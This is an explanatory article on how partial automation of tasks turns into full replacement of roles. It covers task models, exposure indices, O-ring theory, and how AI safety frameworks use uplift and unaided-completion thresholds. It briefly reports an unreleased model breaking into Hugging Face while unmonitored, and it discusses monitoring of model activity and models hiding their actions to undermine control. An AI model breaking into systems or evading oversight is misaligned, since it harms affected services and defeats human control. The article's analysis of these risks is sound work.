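# When partial automation of tasks becomes full replacement of a human role

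## Tasks, roles and the standard model of automation

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines, including software. It usually happens one part of a job at a time. A paralegal searches documents, drafts filings, speaks to clients and tracks deadlines, and a program that searches the documents leaves the other tasks to the paralegal. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, large language models (LLMs), AI systems that read and write text and code, have taken over parts of many office jobs. They may eventually take over the remaining parts too, and the employer would then no longer need the person. When that will happen, and whether it can be predicted, is primarily a question for labour economics. It also matters to people who assess the dangers of AI, because a system that can do something harmful alone poses a different problem from one that helps a person do it.

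Economists approach the question through tasks. A *task* is a unit of work with its own output, such as drafting a report or connecting a call. A *role* is the bundle of tasks that an employer hires one person to do and holds them responsible for, and an occupation is the statistical category that collects similar roles. The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database describes 1,016 occupations, and *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) counts an average of 18.5 tasks in each. *Replacement* means that the whole role continues without the person. Anything short of that is *partial automation*, even if a machine does 17 of 18 tasks.

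### Four claims in one sentence

The sentence "AI can replace this job" combines four claims: AI may be able to do all the work, an employer may find it worthwhile to hand the work over, employment in the occupation may fall, and the occupation may disappear. None of these guarantees the next, and the later ones can come true without the earlier ones.

Fully automating a task can be possible but not worthwhile, because accuracy is expensive. Li and colleagues model a firm that chooses how accurate an AI system to pay for. More data, more training and larger models all improve accuracy, but with diminishing returns, so the last few percentage points can cost far more than everything before them. The firm stops when the next improvement would cost more than the labour it would save, and for many tasks that happens while a person still has to do part of the work. The researchers calibrate the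 model with data on computer vision, for which they identified 420 tasks in 263 occupations that depend on looking at things. For a firm that builds its own system, only about 11% of the pay for those tasks is worth automating, and most of the saving comes from partial automation.

Li and colleagues conclude that firms will often stop permanently at partial automation. But much depends on who pays for development. In their calculations, the share worth automating rises sharply when one supplier serves every firm in the economy, and the firms that adopt then typically automate the large majority of the task. General-purpose language models reach the market in roughly this way, so the 11% figure is a weak guide to office work.

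Liability can also keep a person in a role. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) scores 2,087 work activities for technical feasibility and for the harm a failure could do. It caps the automation score at 0.3 where a failure could lead to litigation and sets it to zero where a failure could injure or kill. The resulting ranking of occupations deserves little weight, because the caps are assumptions and the scores come from four small open models that were well behind the best systems of the time. Still, an employer who must answer for errors could plausibly keep a person on a task that AI already does well.

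The savings from automating a task also depend on how many other tasks in the role still need a person. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from the economics newsletter aleximas, gives the example of a task that costs $10 million to automate. The firm saves the worker's whole wage if this is the last task left in the role, but it still needs the worker if nineteen other tasks require a person. The difference is greatest when only one person holds the role. An employer with a hundred people in identical roles can automate a twentieth of the work, redistribute the rest and manage with ninety-five, so it can save on wages before every task is automated.

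An occupation can lose most of its jobs without disappearing, as steelwork has in the United States. According to Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, American steelmakers employed more than 500,000 production workers in 1958 and about 100,000 in 2011, a decline caused partly by trade but mostly by technology and changing demand. Occupations can also disappear for reasons other than automation. Bessen followed the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and found that boardinghouse keepers disappeared because demand fell, and telegraph operators because customers switched to newer technology. Elevator operators were the only occupation whose disappearance he attributed largely to automation.

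### How the task model works

The standard economic account of automation began with a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo largely developed its present form. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) gives a recent full statement. In this account, making a product takes a range of tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing less of another. Within a single task, workers and machines are interchangeable, and the task goes to whichever costs less per unit of output. The worker's cost per unit is the wage divided by the worker's output at that task, and the machine's is its price divided by its output.

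Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and processes six insurance claims in that time, so each claim costs $5 in wages. Software that processes a claim for $4 takes over the task, even if it is no better than the clerk in any other respect. If clerks' wages fell to $20 an hour, the cost per claim would drop to about $3.33 and the task would return to the clerks.

In this model, automation happens when machines that were useless at some task become able to do it more cheaply than workers. The workers concerned lose part of their work, which pushes their wages down; economists call this the displacement effect. Production also becomes cheaper and output grows, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do. This is the productivity effect. In the simplest version, the proportional change in a group's wage is

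(1/λ) × (growth in output − share of the group's tasks lost),

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how easily one task can stand in for another. If the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker, output hardly grows and the loss of tasks dominates. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation: it costs workers their tasks and gives the economy little in return.

New tasks have the opposite effect to automation. Acemoglu and colleagues measured both effects for the period 1980 to 2016 by comparing 500 groups of US workers, defined by characteristics such as age, sex and education. In a group that lost 10% of its tasks to automation, wages fell by 12% relative to other groups and hours worked per person fell by 8.2%. In a group that gained 10% more new tasks, wages rose by 8.5% and hours by 26%. The number of tasks a group held explained much of the change in its wages and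 hours.

The model is less useful for understanding the last task. It treats the cost of each task as independent of who does the tasks around it. Later models drop this assumption, either by multiplying the qualities of all tasks together or by linking the steps in a chain. The model also excludes complete replacement, because Acemoglu and colleagues assume that every group of workers has some tasks that neither machines nor any other group can do. This guarantees that everyone in the model has work and that output stays finite. The assumption may well describe the past fairly, but the model is not evidence that some human task will always remain, because that is one of its premises.

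Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, made this objection and worked out what happens without the premise. In his model, a job has two parts that must both be done. If only people can do the second part, better machines make human work scarcer and more valuable, and labour's share of income rises towards 100%. If machines can do both parts, they become substitutes for people rather than complements, and labour's share eventually falls towards zero.

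Even in this model, which was built to show a switch, the reversal comes only some time after machines become able to do the second part. Firms keep all their machines on the first part until machine work is plentiful enough, relative to human work, to make using some of it on the second profitable. Wages level off or grow more slowly than output, and workers' share of income changes far more than the wage does.

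### What exposure indices measure

Most published numbers about AI and jobs come from exposure indices, which are simpler than these models. An *exposure index* scores an occupation by how many of its tasks AI could do or speed up. The best-known one comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), in which human raters and GPT-4 each sorted the tasks in O\*NET into three groups. A task is directly exposed if access to an LLM could cut the time it takes a person by at least half, with no loss of quality. It is indirectly exposed if that would require additional software built on top of the LLM. All other tasks are unexposed.

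The researchers then calculated three scores for each occupation. The lowest counts only directly exposed tasks, the middle one adds indirectly exposed tasks at half weight, and the highest counts both kinds in full. By human ratings, these scores averaged 14%, 30% and 46% across occupations. On the middle score, which the researchers use for their main results, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed.

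The first of those figures is the share of workers who might see a tenth of their tasks change, though it is often misquoted as "80% of jobs". A score of 80% for a single occupation is also easy to misread. On the middle score, an occupation would get 80% if 60% of its tasks were directly exposed and the other 40% were exposed only through additional software, even though all its tasks are exposed to some degree.

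In a hypothetical role of ten equally long tasks, eight are exposed to AI, which halves the time each of them takes. The role's exposure score is 80%, but its total working time falls by 40%, from ten units to six, and a person still works on all ten tasks. Whether the employer then needs fewer people depends on how much more work comes in.

Eloundou and colleagues wrote that their measure does not distinguish between technology that helps workers and technology that displaces them, and they called the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. They also warned that a list of tasks may leave out skills that a job tacitly requires, and that their analysis would be largely invalid if work does not really divide into tasks in this way. Averaging across tasks also makes replacement harder to predict, because a task that the whole role depends on counts for little more than a trivial one. aleximas compares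 management consultants, who have a high score and many interlocking tasks, with long-haul truck drivers, who have a lower score but spend most of their work driving, so that a machine that can drive the truck threatens the whole role.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested AI's abilities more directly by having 41 language models attempt more than 6,000 O\*NET tasks that involve text. People with experience of the job rated each result from 1 to 9. A score of 4 to 6 meant that the output was useful after editing, and 7 or more meant that a manager could accept it unchanged. About 60% of results scored at least 7. Unlike an exposure index, this scale distinguishes helping with a task from completing it. But the study rated tasks one at a time and included only those screened for some likely benefit from an LLM, so it cannot show what share of roles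 AI could carry out from end to end.

### A worked example

The same automation can look different depending on what one counts. Suppose a product requires a set of tasks in fixed proportions, so that none can substitute for another. AI takes over a share *b* of the working time at negligible cost, and people do the rest.

Labour per unit of output is then 1−*b*, so each additional percentage point of automation saves the same amount of work. Output per worker is 1/(1−*b*), which reaches twice its starting level when half the work is automated, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. Going from 50% to 51% raises output per worker by about 2%, while going from 98% to 99% doubles it, because that step halves the work left for people.

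A given workforce can produce that much more only if the workers whose tasks AI has taken over move to the tasks that remain. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation model of AI and economic growth, includes both this case and one in which displaced workers leave the labour force for good. In the second case, output per remaining worker is still 1/(1−*b*) units, but only because there are fewer workers, and total output does not rise.

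Employment in the industry also depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. If labour is the only cost, wages stay the same, and competition keeps prices in line with costs, then the price is proportional to 1−*b*. The *elasticity of demand*, *e*, is the percentage rise in the quantity customers buy when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is constant, the quantity sold is proportional to (1−*b*)^(−*e*). Multiplying this by the labour needed per unit gives employment proportional to (1−*b*)^(1−*e*). Employment therefore grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1, which is a special case of a rule that Bessen derives for technical progress in general.

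| Share automated (*b*) | Labour per unit | Output per worker | Employment if *e* = 1.5 | Employment if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0 | no workers | 0 | 0 |

With a demand elasticity of 1.5, employment has more than tripled when AI does 90% of the work. It keeps growing until AI does all of the work, then drops to zero because extra sales no longer require any labour. With an elasticity of 0.5, about two thirds of the jobs have gone by the 90% mark, so workers in that industry would experience most of the loss under partial automation, before the role itself disappears.

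The cliff in the first case follows from the arithmetic, but only under extreme conditions. One is that demand stays elastic while the price falls a hundredfold. Bessen's rough estimates for three American industries show demand becoming inelastic instead. Its elasticity fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. Early on, lower prices brought in people who could not previously afford the product or who found new uses for it. Later, most of them had what they wanted. Employment in such an industry rises, peaks and declines while people are still doing part of the work, as it did for weavers.

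The other condition is that AI costs next to nothing. Suppose instead that it does each automated task at a tenth of the cost of labour, with the elasticity still at 1.5. Employment then peaks at about 1.35 times its starting level when about 78% of the work is automated, then falls to 1.2 times that level at 90% and 28% of it at 99%. Even a modest running cost therefore makes employment decline before full automation, instead of dropping suddenly at the end. This is because the price cannot fall below a tenth of its starting level, while the labour needed per unit falls to zero. Between 98% and 99% automation, for instance, that labour halves but the price drops by only about 8%.

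If the elasticity is exactly 1, employment stays level at every degree of partial automation, then drops to zero once automation is complete. Labour market observers therefore can't tell from stable employment alone whether AI is doing very little of the work or nearly all of it.

The employment data collected so far are evidence against mass displacement, but they are much less useful for judging how close any particular role is to replacement. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, the shares of American workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI barely changed, according to a Yale Budget Lab analysis presented in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. TechInformed reported that Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, likewise found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, but did find tentative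 signs of slower hiring among workers aged 22 to 25. A tracker discussed in Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* did show more unemployment insurance claims among some exposed groups, including highly educated workers and those in the technology sector, though its creators caution that other economic forces could have produced the same pattern.

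### What "sudden" and "nonlinear" refer to

Anyone predicting that replacement will be sudden has to specify which quantity jumps. In the worked example, labour per unit never does. Output per worker is nonlinear, but it accelerates smoothly, if steeply. Employment can be nonlinear in another sense, by changing direction, and it drops abruptly at 100% automation only if it was still substantial just before. The example assumes constant wages, but in the task model wages can fall well before replacement if workers lose tasks and output hardly grows. Two people who disagree about whether automation is "nonlinear" may be thinking of different columns of the table.

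A claim that the change is sudden also has to say whether it is sudden relative to the share *b*, to AI capability or to time. A steady improvement in capability could automate tasks one by one, or could do little for years and then bring a whole group of similar tasks within reach. Mertens and colleagues call the first pattern a "rising tide" and the second "crashing waves", and their results favour the rising tide. In their data, AI's success rate is only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that take a person ten times as long, so AI does not go from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing within a narrow range of task lengths. Success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continued, success rates on most tasks in the study would reach between 88% and 97% by 2030, which the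 researchers regard as the fast end of what is likely.

How quickly a role is replaced also depends on how quickly firms adopt AI. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), which models the economic effects of rapid AI adoption, treats the effective rate of automation as the share of tasks AI can do multiplied by an adoption rate that changes over time. If AI became able to do a whole role this month and firms took ten years to adopt it, employment in the occupation might decline gradually over the decade even if each employer switched overnight. But where firms have already connected an AI system to their records and tools, a small improvement in the model may reach all of them with the next software update.

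For the same reason, AI can replace a person in a particular role suddenly even if its average performance over thousands of tasks improves smoothly. Mertens and colleagues measured how often AI succeeds across a broad range of work. That success rate can rise by a few percentage points a year, while a particular role stops needing a person as soon as AI does the last remaining task well enough to go unsupervised.

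## Uplift to humans and unaided completion as measures of risk

Whether a role still needs a person depends on what that person adds to the work AI can already do. Finding out requires three success rates on the same piece of work: *h* for a person working alone, *a* for AI working alone, and *c* for the person working with AI. *Uplift* is *c* − *h*, the increase in the person's success rate from using AI. *Human contribution* is *c* − *a*, the increase over AI's success rate alone when the person is involved. *Unaided completion* means that AI finishes a whole piece of work, from instruction to usable result, with no human step, and *a* is the rate at which this happens.

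AI developers use uplift and unaided completion to decide when a system is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. How much the person contributes to the work gets less attention, although it determines when an employer can do without them.

### A worked example over three years

In this invented example, a person succeeds at a task 40% of the time without AI, and AI improves each year. A success is worth 1,000, and the person costs 100 per attempt. The AI costs the same with or without the person, so its cost doesn't affect the comparison.

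| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone (*h*) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| AI alone (*a*) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Person with AI (*c*) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Uplift (*c* − *h*) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Human contribution (*c* − *a*) | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Value per attempt with the person, less their cost | 500 | 600 | 700 |
| Value per attempt without the person | 50 | 500 | 780 |

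The person costs 100, a tenth of 1,000, so they are worth paying for as long as human contribution exceeds 0.10. Human contribution falls below that level between years two and three, but uplift rises by 0.10 that year, just as it did the year before. An employer who tracked only uplift would see AI making the worker more productive every year and would miss the point at which the worker was no longer worth employing.

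The reason is that uplift has two parts:

*c* − *h* = (*c* − *a*) + (*a* − *h*).

Uplift is the sum of the human contribution and AI's lead over the person. In year one, AI is much worse than the person, so its lead is −0.35, and the uplift of 0.20 exists only because the two work well together. In year three, AI's lead makes up 0.38 of the 0.40 uplift. A trial that compares people with and without AI measures only *c* and *h*, so it cannot separate the two parts unless AI also attempts the work alone.

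Comparing AI with an unaided person can mislead in the other direction. AI overtakes the unaided person between years one and two, but in year two the employer still earns more by keeping the person (600 against 500), presumably because the person catches some of AI's mistakes. If a success were worth 10,000, even the last two percentage points of human contribution would be worth 200, and the person would stay through year three. Human contribution can also turn negative if people overrule AI when it is right, and uplift can still be large in that case.

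### The case for tracking uplift

The argument for measuring uplift in dangerous work starts from the fact that most harm still requires a person who wants to cause it. Probably many more people have a motive than have the necessary skills, so a model that raises a novice's chance of success from almost nothing to a few per cent increases the number of people who could do serious damage, even if the model could do none alone. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines the levels of capability the company considers dangerous, similarly describes the danger at its lower biological threshold as more frequent attacks by non-state groups using known agents.

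But a person with bad intentions can leave the work of an attack to AI, and can start thousands of runs. Some harm may not need a person with bad intentions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about the first model the company rated at its highest level for hacking, plans for malicious users and for a model that takes unauthorised actions when no malicious user is involved. Uplift cannot measure this second danger, because there is no person whose success rate rises.

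Uplift also tends to appear before reliable unaided completion, which makes it useful as an early warning. In the table, uplift has already reached 0.20 when AI alone succeeds only 5% of the time. A developer that waited for reliable unaided completion would act one or two years later. If AI can do the work alone, a novice can hand it over, so the novice's success rate with AI should be at least *a*. For someone who could achieve almost nothing without AI, nearly all of AI's unaided ability is therefore counted in uplift.

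This reasoning does not hold for experts. An expert who succeeds 40% of the time gains nothing by handing the work to an AI that succeeds 5% of the time, so a trial with experts could find no uplift from a system that already sometimes completes the work alone. Uplift also cannot exceed 1 − *h*, so an expert who succeeds 90% of the time can gain at most ten percentage points, however good AI becomes. Even for novices, the early warning is useful only once, because after uplift has passed the threshold, a further rise may mean either that AI has become a better assistant or that it can do the work without the person.

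Another argument for measuring uplift is that making and releasing a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and laboratory work, while a language model supplies only information. As long as people have to do the physical work, the important question is how much AI improves their chances of success.

This argument is strong in biology and chemistry but weak in hacking and AI research, where almost all the work happens on computers. It may not hold forever even in biology. OpenAI's higher biological threshold covers a model that can be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention.

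### The case for tracking unaided completion

The main argument for measuring unaided completion is that when an AI can do the task alone, the number of skilled people no longer limits the number of attempts. Suppose 200 people can attempt some harmful act, each tries once, and AI raises their success rate from 5% to 15%. They now succeed 30 times instead of 10. If an AI working alone succeeds only 0.5% of the time, but someone runs it 100,000 times, it succeeds 500 times.

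By an employer's standards, this AI is far from ready to replace anyone. It is one-tenth as likely to succeed as an unaided person, and having a person work with it raises its success rate by 14.5 percentage points. But an employer usually loses materials or customers when an attempt fails, whereas an attacker may lose only some computing time. Unaided AI can therefore become useful for causing harm at a much lower success rate than it would need to take over a job.

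Such a low success rate is also easy to miss. A developer that tested this AI 100 times would have a 61% chance of seeing no successes, and would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

How much an attacker gains from running AI many times depends on why the AI fails. If each run has an independent 0.5% chance of success, 1,000 runs against a single target have an over 99% chance of succeeding at least once. If the AI instead always succeeds against one target in 200 and never against the others, repeating runs against the same target doesn't help, and the attacker needs 100,000 different targets to get 500 successes. Real systems probably fall between these two cases.

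A stronger objection is that attempts on this scale are conspicuous and that defenders can automate too. In the example, 99,500 attempts fail, and each may leave traces. AI companies can also block the accounts responsible, though not if attackers run the model on their own computers. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cites the potential for automated cyber-defence as a reason not to recommend the most expensive security for models that greatly assist hackers. The objection is weaker where one success is enough to cause a catastrophe, or where defenders are slow to fix the flaws that AI finds.

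Unaided completion also matters because it leaves no person who could refuse to take part or notice harm. A group planning an attack has to recruit specialists, any of whom might decline, lose their nerve or go to the police. In ordinary work, an employee may notice that a routine assignment has turned into something harmful. A process that runs without people loses these checks, even if nobody decides to remove them.

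However, AI systems can also refuse requests, and other AI systems can monitor them. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to get around its restrictions on hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that monitors a model's internal activity as it works and alerts staff to apparent violations. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

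These are real safeguards, but they fail in different ways from people. A specialist who refuses is hard to replace, whereas a user refused by a model can reword the request and try again. Monitoring works only where the developer has switched it on. During a test in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do.

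The best measure therefore depends on the kind of harm. Where physical work limits the number of attempts, as in biology, uplift to people captures most of the danger for now. If software can do every step, unaided completion is the better measure, and a success rate far too low to interest an employer may still be cause for concern.

### How safety frameworks word their thresholds

The leading AI developers have published frameworks with *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still sorts capabilities into the framework's two levels, High and Critical. A High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating also requires them during development. Google's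 current framework dates from April 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. Meta updated its policy in April and renamed it the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Threshold | What AI must be able to do | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, High | Help novices create known threats | Uplift |
| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the full cycle without people | Uplift or unaided completion |
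| OpenAI: cybersecurity, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations | Mainly unaided completion |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without people, or carry out novel attacks from a general goal | Unaided completion |
| OpenAI: AI self-improvement, High | Help as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Uplift |
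| OpenAI: AI self-improvement, Critical | Act as a superhuman research scientist, or make progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Unaided completion or pace of progress |
| Google: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Uplift |
| Google: cyber | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Uplift |
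| Google: AI research, acceleration | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | Pace of progress |
| Google: AI research, automation | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities | Unaided completion |
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds | Uplift |
| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons | Stand in for a world-leading specialist on a well-resourced team | Replacement of one role |
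| Anthropic: AI research | Replace the whole research staff, or double the pace of progress | Unaided completion or pace of progress |
| Meta: weaponisation | Contribute substantially to a catastrophic scenario | Uplift |

For known biological weapons, the frameworks largely agree on using uplift to non-experts as the measure. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example. Google instead describes actors by their resources, which differs slightly because a poorly funded group could include an expert. A non-expert standard makes sense because non-experts have the most to gain from AI, since they start with almost no chance of success, and they far outnumber experts.

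Meta changed the wording of its thresholds, which probably brings more systems within them. The test in the earlier version, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, was whether AI would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. On a strict reading, that test could exclude a model if a determined group had any other way to achieve the same result. The current test is whether AI would "substantially contribute". A model can meet it by raising the chance of success from 10% to 40%, even though success was already possible without it.

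Uplift also depends on what people have available without the new model. OpenAI measures uplift for its biological High threshold against the tools available in 2021, and Google uses a baseline without generative AI. In the three-year example, the year-three system gives an uplift of 0.40 over a person with no AI but only 0.10 over a person with the previous year's system. A developer that compared each model only with its predecessor could release a series of models that each seemed to add little, while the total uplift became large. Fixed baselines avoid this problem. However, once a model reaches a threshold, Google may judge the added risk of releasing it to be low if other companies already offer similar capabilities with few safeguards.

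The frameworks differ most on hacking. OpenAI's thresholds depend mainly on whether AI can carry out the work from end to end, whereas Google's depends on how much AI helps attackers. The difference may be smaller in practice, because Google measures uplift by the expected harm it adds. Expected harm depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate, so a weak AI could count as providing uplift if an attacker runs it 100,000 times. But Google's cyber threshold is part of its misuse rules, which cover people who use AI to cause harm. For a model acting on its own, Google uses a different threshold, based on whether the model could hide its actions and understand its situation well enough to undermine human control.

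OpenAI also leaves a gap in its treatment of unaided action by setting no capability threshold for "long-range autonomy". It defines this as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions that would be enough to cause one of the harms at its High level. This is close to a general measure of unaided completion for dangerous work, but OpenAI studies it only as a research category.

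### Thresholds for AI research

The frameworks distinguish most clearly between helping people and replacing them when the work is AI research. Google has one level for accelerating this research and another for automating it, and recommends stronger security against theft for the second. It expects acceleration to come from AI systems built into a company's workflows, so a thief who took only the model would get less of the benefit. A model that could automate the research would be far more valuable to steal, because anyone with enough computing power could use it to quickly develop much more capable systems.

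Both Google and Anthropic include cost in their definitions of full automation. Google's level requires AI to do the work at about the same total cost as the people, while Anthropic's allows AI to cost up to five times as much. If a research staff cost $100 million a year, an AI that could do all its work for $400 million would meet Anthropic's condition, even though switching would not save an employer money. Allowing the higher cost makes sense for a safety threshold, because a company or government in a race might pay four times as much for research that it could expand without hiring.

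Anthropic's condition is more demanding in another respect, because it requires AI that can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers. Google's refers to "any team", which could mean every team or just one. According to Anthropic's (2026) change log, the company's 2025 policy had a lower threshold, which was AI that could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be worth adding.

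A threshold for full automation gives no warning while AI does nearly all of the work. AI that did 95% of researchers' work could make each of them up to 20 times as productive, by the earlier formula for output per worker, without reaching the threshold. Measures of the pace of progress avoid this weakness because they reflect AI's effect on research whether or not people remain involved.

Anthropic defines its pace threshold as a doubling of the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double progress. In its example, more computing power and better algorithms would normally combine to give a ninefold improvement in a year. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement.

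Pace thresholds have the opposite weakness to tests of a model's abilities, because they may detect a change only after it has begun. OpenAI therefore calls its fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator and the superhuman research agent a leading one. GPT-6.2 Astra has already reached the company's lower threshold for AI research, which measures uplift. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated the model High for self-improvement in November 2026.

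None of the thresholds in the table measures human contribution directly. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons comes closest, because it depends on whether a team with AI can do without a specialist it would previously have had to recruit. A system that meets this threshold gives uplift to the team and replaces the specialist, so the choice of measure depends on whose role is being assessed.

AI can become able to replace a research staff while the staff is still useful. In year two of the worked example, AI alone does better than the person alone, but the two together do better still. A laboratory in that position could continue its research without its researchers but would still have good reason to keep them. Outsiders therefore cannot conclude that a laboratory's AI is unable to do the research alone just because the laboratory is still hiring.

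## Jobs in which every task must be done well

How long a person keeps adding value to AI's work depends partly on how the tasks in a role fit together. In *O-ring production*, the qualities of all the tasks multiply, so one bad task spoils the result. A skilful operation does little good after a wrong diagnosis, and a good closing speech rarely saves a lawyer who missed the filing deadline. In the standard task model, by contrast, automating one task leaves the others unchanged. When machines take over part of an O-ring job, the human part can become more valuable, so a worker's rising pay is weak evidence of how soon machines will be able to do the rest.

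### Kremer's O-ring theory

The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded in 1986 because its O-rings, a type of rubber seal, failed in the cold. Kremer (1993) used the idea in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* to explain why incomes differ so much between countries.

In his model, making a product takes *n* tasks. A worker's skill at a task is the average share of the product's maximum value that remains when that worker does it. A skill of 0.95 can describe someone who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product otherwise, or someone who always reduces its value by 5%. Expected output is proportional to all *n* skills multiplied together.

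Small differences in skill therefore compound. If every worker has a skill of 0.99, a five-task product keeps 95% of its value and a twenty-task product keeps 82%. At a skill of 0.9, these figures fall to 59% and 12%. In Kremer's example, halving skill in two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, cuts an economy's output by 75%, however well everyone else works.

Firms in this model cannot make up for poor work by hiring more people. A restaurant, for example, cannot replace one good chef with two mediocre ones. A skilled worker is worth most to a firm whose other workers are also skilled. Kremer suggests that this is one reason secretaries at investment banks earn more than those at retail banks.

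The same reasoning applies when a machine, rather than a colleague, does the other steps reliably. The economist David Autor argued in 2015, in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), that if computers make some steps of a process cheaper, faster or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

### The focus effect

For simplicity, Kremer gave each task its own worker. In most real roles, one person does many tasks, so automating one frees time for the others. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds this to the model. The worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, and a machine can do any task at a given quality. As machines take over tasks, the worker spends more time on each remaining one and does it better, which is known as the focus effect.

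In the version of the model that aleximas sets out, the quality of a human task is proportional to the time spent on it. Suppose that all *n* tasks are alike, and set the worker's original quality on each of them to 1. If machines take over *k* tasks, each remaining task gets *n*/(*n*−*k*) times as much of the worker's time, and its quality rises by the same factor. Let *q* be the machine's quality, measured against the worker's original quality. Multiplying the qualities of all *n* tasks gives

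output = *q*^*k* × (*n*/(*n*−*k*))^(*n*−*k*).

With full automation, output is *q*^*n*. The table shows a job of five tasks and a machine as good as the original worker (*q* = 1).

| Tasks automated (*k*) | Quality of each human task | Output | Change from one fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.44 | +1.44 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 4.63 | +2.19 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 6.25 | +1.62 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | −1.25 |
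| 5 | no human task | 1 | −4 |

The machine is no better than the worker at any task, so all of the gain comes from the worker's extra time. Output is highest when the worker keeps two tasks. Automating the fifth task returns output to its starting level, but the firm no longer pays a wage.

A machine can improve the result even if it is much worse than the worker. Automating one task out of five raises output if *q* is above 0.8^4, or about 0.41, because the improvement in the other four tasks outweighs the poor machine work. Automating four tasks raises output if *q* is above 0.67. Gans and Goldfarb therefore argue that exposure indices, which add tasks up, overstate displacement when the tasks depend on one another.

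### Automating several tasks at once

In the table, the second automated task adds more output than the first. Suppose each machine costs 1.7 units of output. Automating one task leaves the firm with 2.44 − 1.7 = 0.74, which is less than the 1 it had before. Automating two leaves it with 4.63 − 3.4 = 1.23. A firm that assessed each task separately would reject both machines, though it would gain by buying them together. Gans and Goldfarb conclude more generally that firms may have to automate several tasks at once, even if the machines improve smoothly.

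With the same machine cost and a steadily rising *q*, the firm automates nothing until *q* reaches about 0.975, then automates two tasks at once. It automates a third at about 1.01, a fourth at about 1.38, and the fifth at about 5.

Machines therefore take over the first four of the five tasks while their quality rises by about 40%, but they take over the last only after quality has more than tripled from that level. A forecast extrapolated from the first four tasks would predict the worker's replacement far too early, and the long pause that follows could wrongly suggest that the last task is safe from automation.

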